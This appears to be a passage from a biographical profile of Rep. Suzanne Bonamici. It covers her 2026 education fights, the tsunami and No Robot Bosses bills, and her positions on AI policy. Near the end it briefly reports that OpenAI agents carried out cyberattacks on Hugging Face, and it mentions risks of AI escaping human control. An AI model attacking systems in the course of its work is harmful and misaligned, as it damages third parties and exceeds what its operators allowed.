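By 2026 Bonamici was defending the Department of Education itself. President Trump's education secretary, Linda McMahon, was dismantling it by moving its work to other federal agencies. In June the department announced that special education services would go to the Department of Health and Human Services and civil rights work to the Department of Justice.

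On June 25 Bonamici introduced articles of impeachment against McMahon, the first such attempt by Democrats. According to ABC News' *'It's completely out of bounds'* (2026), the articles accuse McMahon of a "willful and systemic refusal to comply with the law", of breaching the public's trust and of making false statements to Congress. Bonamici called the transfers illegal, arguing that Congress had put these programs in the Education Department and a secretary could not move them alone. McMahon was using interagency agreements, which let one agency arrange for another to do some of its work. Bonamici said such agreements were not meant for this.

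McMahon replied that House Democrats apparently considered it impeachable to try "to improve student outcomes and reduce the federal bureaucracy." She pointed to low test scores, school closures during COVID and the failed launch of a new student aid form. Those are reasons for wanting to change the department, or to ask Congress to abolish it, but they are not a response to the charge that she lacked the authority to do it herself.

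Education Department officials also made a more relevant defense, saying that the department had broad authority to move the services, that it would keep policy and oversight, and that students would lose no rights. The dispute is therefore partly about what it means to move a program. The arrangement resembles an ordinary contract if Education Department officials still make the decisions and another agency only handles the daily work. But Bonamici's objection is much stronger if the other agency decides which civil rights complaints to pursue, because the department then has little more than nominal control.

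Even then, impeachment is a drastic way to resolve a disagreement over a statute, because a court could settle it. Bonamici's best answer is that she also accused McMahon of lying to Congress, and Congress cannot supervise a department whose secretary misleads it. But that charge depends on whether McMahon's particular statements were lies.

The resolution had more than a dozen Democratic co-sponsors but poor prospects. Impeachment requires a majority vote in the House, which Republicans held, and conviction requires two-thirds of the Senate, far more seats than the Democrats have. Unless the House acts before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the resolution will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

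### A new plan for schools

On September 17, less than seven weeks before the election, Bonamici introduced the Transforming Education for the Future Act. Congresswoman Suzanne Bonamici's *Bonamici Unveils Legislative Plan to Transform K-12 Education* (2026) lists the pandemic, social media, generative AI and the dismantling of the department among the reasons schools need a new law. The bill would:

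- fully fund the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the main federal law on special education;
- expand career and technical education, arts, civics, humanities and project-based learning;
- reduce state and federal reliance on standardized test scores and use several measures of achievement;
- address discrimination, bias and racial segregation in schools;
- invest in educators' pay and working conditions.

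Full funding of special education is probably the most concrete promise. In 1975 Congress set a goal of paying 40 percent of the average per-student cost for each child in special education, and it has never come close. School districts have to cover the difference, so more federal money would free local money for other things.

The testing provision goes further than her position in 2015, when she welcomed ESSA for returning decisions to states and districts. This bill aims to reduce the states' reliance on test scores as well as the federal government's. State officials who like their tests could object that she was replacing one federal preference with another. She would presumably answer that the new measures add information rather than remove it, but that is true only if states keep publishing comparable scores for each group of students.

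Bonamici called the bill "a blueprint", which is a fair description. A Republican House was unlikely to pass it, but Democrats could work from it if they won.

### The 2026 election and the contest for chair

Democrats won the House on November 3, 2026, and Bonamici won her own district with 71.3 percent of the vote to 28.5 percent for Barbara Kahl, a Republican veterinarian. Bonamici's share was more than two points higher than in 2024. By late May, she had raised about $640,000 and Kahl had raised $1,191. On November 18, PBS News' *Democrats nominate Hakeem Jeffries to become House speaker, a historic first* (2026) reported that the party had nominated Jeffries to lead the new House.

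Bonamici was by then running to chair the full Education Committee. She set out her child-care platform on November 16 in *My Plan for the Education and Labor Committee* (2026), an op-ed for the news site 535. She wants Congress to start by renewing two programs and giving them much more money. The Child Care and Development Block Grant helps lower-income families pay for care, and Congress last renewed it in 2014. Head Start prepares young children from poor families for school, and Congress last renewed it in 2007. She would also dedicate funding to child-care workers, and then work toward universal child care.

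The block grant reaches only 14 percent of eligible children, by Bonamici's figures. Serving all of them would take about seven times as many places, though not every family would want one. Higher pay for workers would add to the cost. If one worker looks after four babies and earns $32,000 a year, wages alone come to $8,000 per child. At $40,000, they come to $10,000, which parents or the government must cover. But Bonamici is right to address subsidies and pay together, because without better pay, subsidies may mostly give families money for places that do not exist.

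Her figures for the benefits are less reliable. She cited one estimate that the lack of affordable care costs families $134 billion, without saying over what period, and another that it will cost the economy up to $329 billion over ten years. The second is about $33 billion a year, so the two can't be measuring the same thing. She also cited the economist James Heckman for savings of $4 to $16 on every dollar spent on early education. The highest returns come from small, intensive programs for very poor children, and a national system might not match them.

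Scott had said before the election that he would seek the post, according to *A Top Democrat Breaks Down His Party's Plans for K-12* (Klein, 2026) in Education Week. The case for him is mostly his experience. He led the committee's Democrats during the ESSA negotiations, chaired the committee from 2019 to 2023 and has been ranking member since. Bonamici thanked him in 2015 for his "tremendous leadership" on ESSA. The party also usually gives weight to seniority, and Scott is first on the committee's list of Democrats. Bonamici is fourth, also behind Joe Courtney of Connecticut and Frederica Wilson of Florida.

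Scott was also already acting on the issue behind her impeachment resolution, having introduced a bill to return the civil rights office to the Education Department, as Klein (2026) reported in mid-November. The bill needs only ordinary majorities to pass, though Trump could veto it, while removing McMahon would take two-thirds of the Senate. When his colleagues re-elected him as ranking member for the current Congress, Scott promised to seek common ground with Republicans and to stand up to the administration, according to Ferguson in *Scott Re-Elected to Lead House Democrats*. Bonamici said much the same about her own subcommittee post.

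Bonamici and Scott differ so little on policy that the best argument for her is probably that he has led the committee's Democrats for more than a decade. They could change leaders without losing expertise, since she has been the senior Democrat on the schools subcommittee since 2023 and has a detailed bill ready. Democrats who expect two years of fights with the department might still prefer Scott because he has already run the full committee under a Trump administration.

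Either of them would have limited power even as chair, because other committees decide how much money programs receive and Trump can veto what Congress passes. PBS News' *Democrats plan to use new power to rein in Trump's education agenda* (2026) made the same point about Democrats' tools in general. The contest appeared undecided as of December 6, 2026, with no winner reported.

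## The Science Committee and artificial intelligence

Bonamici joined the House Science Committee in her first weeks in Congress in 2012, and her office still listed her as a member in November 2026. The committee oversees most civilian federal research. The agencies it oversees include the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which forecasts weather and issues tsunami warnings. From 2013 through 2018 she was ranking member of the environment subcommittee, which handles NOAA. Since 2019 all her subcommittee leadership posts have been on the Education Committee.

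### The tsunami bill

Bonamici's district includes part of the Oregon coast, which faces the Cascadia subduction zone, an offshore fault capable of a magnitude 9 earthquake. On July 31, 2014, she introduced the Tsunami Warning, Education, and Research Act (H.R. 5309). It would have authorized $27 million a year for three years for NOAA's tsunami programs, whose previous authorization expired in 2012.

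Warning and education deal with different tsunami dangers. In the open ocean, a tsunami travels at about the square root of gravity times depth. In water 4,000 meters deep that is √(9.8 × 4,000), or roughly 200 meters a second, so a wave from Japan takes about ten hours to reach Oregon. That gives deep-sea pressure sensors time to detect it and officials time to clear the beaches. A wave from Cascadia could arrive within half an hour. People near the shore would have to treat the shaking as the warning and head uphill, which they are more likely to do if someone has taught them to.

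The House passed the bill by voice vote that September, but it did not become law before the Congress ended. Bonamici reintroduced it in January 2015 as H.R. 34, and the House passed it again within days. In late 2016 the House replaced its whole text with the 21st Century Cures Act, a large and well-known medical research law, because it was convenient to use a bill already partway through Congress. Bonamici is therefore the official sponsor of the Cures Act, though it has little to do with the bill she wrote.

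The tsunami provisions became law in April 2017 as part of the Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Act. They authorized $25.8 million a year through 2021, slightly less per year than Bonamici had first proposed but for more years. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress still had to decide each year how much NOAA would get.

### The House AI Task Force

In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a House task force to recommend federal policy on artificial intelligence. Each leader appointed twelve members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the task force, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The Office of the Speaker of the House (2024) listed Bonamici among the original members, and she was still a member when the task force published its report that December, according to *House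 Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, 2024).

Obernolte said at a 2026 hearing that the report contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). It called for better methods of testing AI models and for a permanent National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. It recommended investing in AI teaching from kindergarten through high school and training teachers. It also called for more routes into AI jobs and for Congress to monitor how labor law applies as employers adopt AI.

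Several of these recommendations match Bonamici's interests, but the members issued the report jointly, so it is not clear which, if any, came from her. The recommendation on labor law is much milder than the bill on automated hiring she had introduced nine months earlier. More than a year after the report came out, Obernolte was still asking Congress to make the research resource permanent.

She set out her own priorities more clearly in an interview with FedScoop the week after the launch, published as *As House task force work begins, Rep. Bonamici is ‘very worried’*. She wanted to work on bias, privacy, discrimination and the use of people's data or likeness without consent. She was also interested in how much energy AI uses, and had noticed that people in briefings meant different things by "ethical AI".

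In that election year, she worried about fake recordings of candidates. She admitted that she did not know the remedy, but in the long run she favored teaching people to recognize AI-generated content, starting with young children, some of whom think a little person lives inside an Amazon Alexa. But fakes keep improving, so a child who learns to spot today's errors may be confidently wrong about next year's videos. Lessons on checking where a recording came from would stay useful longer.

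### AI in schools

Bonamici argued at a February 2026 hearing of the schools subcommittee, where she is ranking member, that schools should prepare teachers before relying on AI. In House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Bonamici Opening Remarks at Subcommittee Hearing on AI* (2026), she said that AI can translate, help plan lessons and tailor material to each student, but that if used badly it could violate students' privacy, widen gaps between schools and "quash critical thinking skills."

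Most of her evidence came from Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had testified to the full committee in January. A third of students reported having personal conversations with AI on devices or platforms their schools provided. Only one teacher in ten had training or information on what to do if a student's AI use seemed harmful. In one study, half of students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher, and seven in ten teachers worried that it weakened important skills.

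A skeptic could accept all these figures and still conclude that schools should keep AI out until someone shows that it helps. Bonamici warned at the same hearing that schools without new technology would fall further behind. Both of her warnings can be right, but only if well-trained teachers can use AI to improve learning, and surveys about worry and connection cannot show whether they can. Her best answer to the skeptic is that AI is already in schools "for better or worse", so students need guidance whatever adults decide. That is a good argument for teaching students about AI, but a much weaker one for using AI to teach them other subjects.

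She also wants more humanities education, extending her argument for STEAM. She told the hearing that technology companies now hire humanities majors, and cited Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, who studied literature and looks for employees who are kind, curious and good at communicating. This evidence has the same weakness as the employers' comments that support her case for STEAM.

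Bonamici was by then working on a bill covering both schools and jobs. She had outlined it in Office of Rep. Suzanne Bonamici's *Bonamici Announces Human-Centered Framework to Address AI Education and Workforce Readiness* (2026). For schools, it would:

- support training for teachers and model curricula backed by research;
- restrict the commercial use of student data and set security standards;
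- give parents a larger role;
- leave curriculum and teaching methods to states and schools.

The research requirement is sensible but hard to meet. A careful study of a classroom tool can take years, and AI models change within months, so schools will often have evidence only about a product they no longer use.

### Questions for the White House science adviser

On January 14, 2026, the day before she announced that framework, Bonamici questioned President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, at a Science subcommittee hearing called "Advancing America's AI Action Plan". The hearing was about the strategy that the Trump administration had published the previous July. Bonamici, who had come from an Education Committee hearing on AI, said the plan treated leadership as a race to build infrastructure and deploy AI quickly, and that the country could not lead "by building faster and training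 slower."

| Bonamici asked | Kratsios answered |
|---|---|
| What steps will federal agencies take to give schools and job trainers usable guidance, and how will dismantling the Education Department disrupt them? | The president created an AI education task force three months before the plan came out. It runs a national student challenge and has more than 200 commitments of free resources from companies and other groups. The Labor Department has awarded over $100 million for AI skills training. |
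| What will the Labor Department's planned AI workforce research hub measure, and when will Congress see results? | He was not familiar with the program and would check. |
| What resources will teachers and institutions get, so that the plan does not become an unfunded mandate? | An executive order calls for more than a million industry-driven apprenticeships a year. |

Kratsios did not answer the part about the Education Department. Bonamici returned to it in her closing remarks, saying that dismantling the department and cutting teacher training and education research seemed contrary to the goal.

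Bonamici and Kratsios agreed that students and workers need AI skills but disagreed about who should provide the training. Kratsios said the administration did not have all the tools it needed, and that companies and nonprofits were eager to help. His approach is faster, since a company can offer a free course without waiting for Congress to pass a budget. Bonamici was "a bit skeptical" of teacher training that came entirely from industry. She did not elaborate, but a company selling AI to schools has little reason to teach teachers when not to use it.

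Kratsios and Bonamici disagreed over research partly because they were counting different things. Kratsios had told the committee's chair earlier that AI was the one area where the administration's proposed budgets had kept funding steady, while Bonamici was objecting to cuts in research more broadly. Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's ranking member, said the 2026 budget had cut NIST by $325 million. A government short of money can reasonably protect its most promising field first. But it is hard to defend promoting AI in classrooms while cutting the education research Bonamici mentioned, because schools would learn from that research whether AI helps students.

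Her plan for workers also has a weakness. It would expand apprenticeships, community college programs and short credentials for jobs that AI affects. Her framework statement supports this with a Stanford finding that employment of early-career workers in such jobs fell by 13 percent. But if employers are hiring fewer beginners because AI does their work, training more beginners for the same jobs will not help much. Training works better where AI changes a job than where it removes one. She also proposes regular reports on which programs succeed, and these might at least show where training helps.

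### The No Robot Bosses Act

Bonamici's most detailed AI proposal deals with software that helps employers decide whom to hire, promote or fire. She introduced the first version with Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, in March 2024 (LegiScan, *US HB7621*, 2024), after a similar bill in the Senate. She introduced the current version, H.R. 6371, on December 3, 2025.

Bonamici says in *No Robot Bosses Act of 2025* (Office of Rep. Suzanne Bonamici, 2025) that 70 percent of companies already use some AI-based tool in hiring, and that tools trained on biased or incomplete data can repeat the bias. She thinks low-wage applicants face the greatest risk because retailers and restaurants increasingly use such tools.

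The October 2025 draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025), covers employers with 11 or more workers, including contractors. They could never rely on software alone for an employment decision. To use its output at all, an employer would have to:

- test beforehand that the software works, complies with discrimination law and NIST's guidelines on AI risk, and has no discriminatory impact;
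- have it independently tested for bias at least once a year and publish the results;
- tell applicants, before accepting an application, what the software measures and how to challenge a decision;
- have a qualified person check the output independently;
- explain the decision in plain language within seven days and hand over the data behind it;
- let the person dispute the output and appeal to someone other than the original checker.

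Workers managed by software could ask for a human manager instead. The duty to explain resembles the one lenders have under the fair-lending law Bonamici worked on at the FTC.

The testing and the human checks catch different errors. Suppose the software passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 equally qualified women. A manager who reads rejected applications one at a time may find each rejection reasonable, and the gap shows up only in the totals. If the software misread one woman's résumé, she could point that out on appeal, but the error would not be visible in the totals.

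People could sue even if they had agreed to private arbitration. They would have to notify the Labor Department but would not have to go through it first. HR Daily Advisor's *Congress Introduces ‘No Robot Bosses Act’* also reports that courts could award $5,000 to $20,000 per violation, or up to $40,000 if the violation was willful or repeated. If an employer screened 500 applicants with untested software and a court awarded the minimum for each, the total would be $2.5 million, though judges would have to consider what the employer could afford.

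Employers could fairly object that the draft is far too broad. It covers any software that "uses computation" to aid a decision, including decisions about scheduling. A restaurant with 12 workers that makes its weekly schedule with an app might owe 624 written explanations a year, one per worker per week. It would also need two qualified people, one to check the app and another to hear appeals. Leaving routine scheduling out of the bill would remove much of this problem without weakening the rules on hiring and firing.

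A more serious objection is that employers might drop the software and return to managers' unaided judgment, which nobody has to test every year. If the software was less biased than the managers, the law would make discrimination worse. Bonamici's office explains why software can be biased but does not compare it with people. The closest she has come to answering the objection is a general remark to FedScoop that rules on technology must protect people without stifling innovation.

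By referring to NIST's voluntary guidelines, the bill would make them, or any successor, compulsory for these tools. The Trump administration plans to rewrite the guidelines, and Kratsios said he wanted to remove political rhetoric from NIST's work. Employers would then have to follow the administration's version, which Bonamici may not want, although the bill's separate tests for discrimination would still apply.

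The bill is still in the Education Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB6371* (2025), and will lapse in early January 2027. Its original Republican co-sponsor, James Moylan, is Guam's delegate and cannot vote on final passage. Senators Edward Markey and Brian Schatz, both Democrats, introduced a Senate version in June 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Edward Markey's *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (2026). If Bonamici wins the contest for chair of the Education Committee, she could schedule a vote on a new version.

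She also supports Rep. Chris Deluzio's Stop Spying Bosses Act, which would require employers to disclose surveillance and limit the data they collect on workers. In *Deluzio, Bonamici Reintroduce Stop Spying Bosses Act*, published by Deluzio's office, she said workers deserve "dignity, not invasions into their personal data."

### State laws and severe risks

Bonamici has said less about whether federal law should override state AI laws, and her remarks are mixed. In 2024, when FedScoop asked what social media and data privacy had taught her about regulating AI, she said, "I don't think we can have 50 different systems", and that the federal government should regulate it. Two years later, Kratsios made nearly the same argument to defend President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. He said that large companies can afford to comply with 50 sets of rules but start-ups cannot.

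In May 2025 the House had already passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, according to GBH's *Trump is trying to ban states from regulating AI* (2025). The final law left out the ban. A vote on the bill is poor evidence of anyone's view of the ban, because the bill also contained much of Trump's tax and spending program.

Her clearest statement came in January 2026, when she wrote that advocates of a moratorium on state laws "have failed to present a national, comprehensive proposal." This fits her earlier remark if she wants federal rules in place before states lose theirs. But she was criticizing the advocates for offering nothing in return, and did not say whether she would accept an override that came with strong federal rules. The No Robot Bosses Act would leave state laws in force, so a company that hires in several states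 would have to follow both the federal rules and any state rules.

In June 2026, a draft of the Great American AI Act proposed overriding state laws for three years. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reported on state legislators' opposition. Bonamici does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft.

She has said even less about severe risks, such as AI systems that attack critical infrastructure or escape human control. The dangers she named in 2024 and 2026 were mainly bias, lost jobs, deepfakes and invasions of privacy. At the January hearing, she spent her five minutes on education and work. Another Democrat, George Whitesides of California, asked Kratsios about AI that improves itself. Kratsios favored federal research on the problem but said that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good.

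In September 2026, after OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face, ten House members asked House leaders to act urgently on AI legislation before "true catastrophes occur." Obernolte and Lieu signed the letter (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Bonamici did not, but neither did more than 400 other members, so this does not show that she disagreed. She also appears to have taken no public position on the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Trahan and Obernolte that would require independent safety reviews of the most powerful AI systems.

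People who worry about these risks could reasonably want her to do more, because the Science Committee oversees NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates advanced models for the government.
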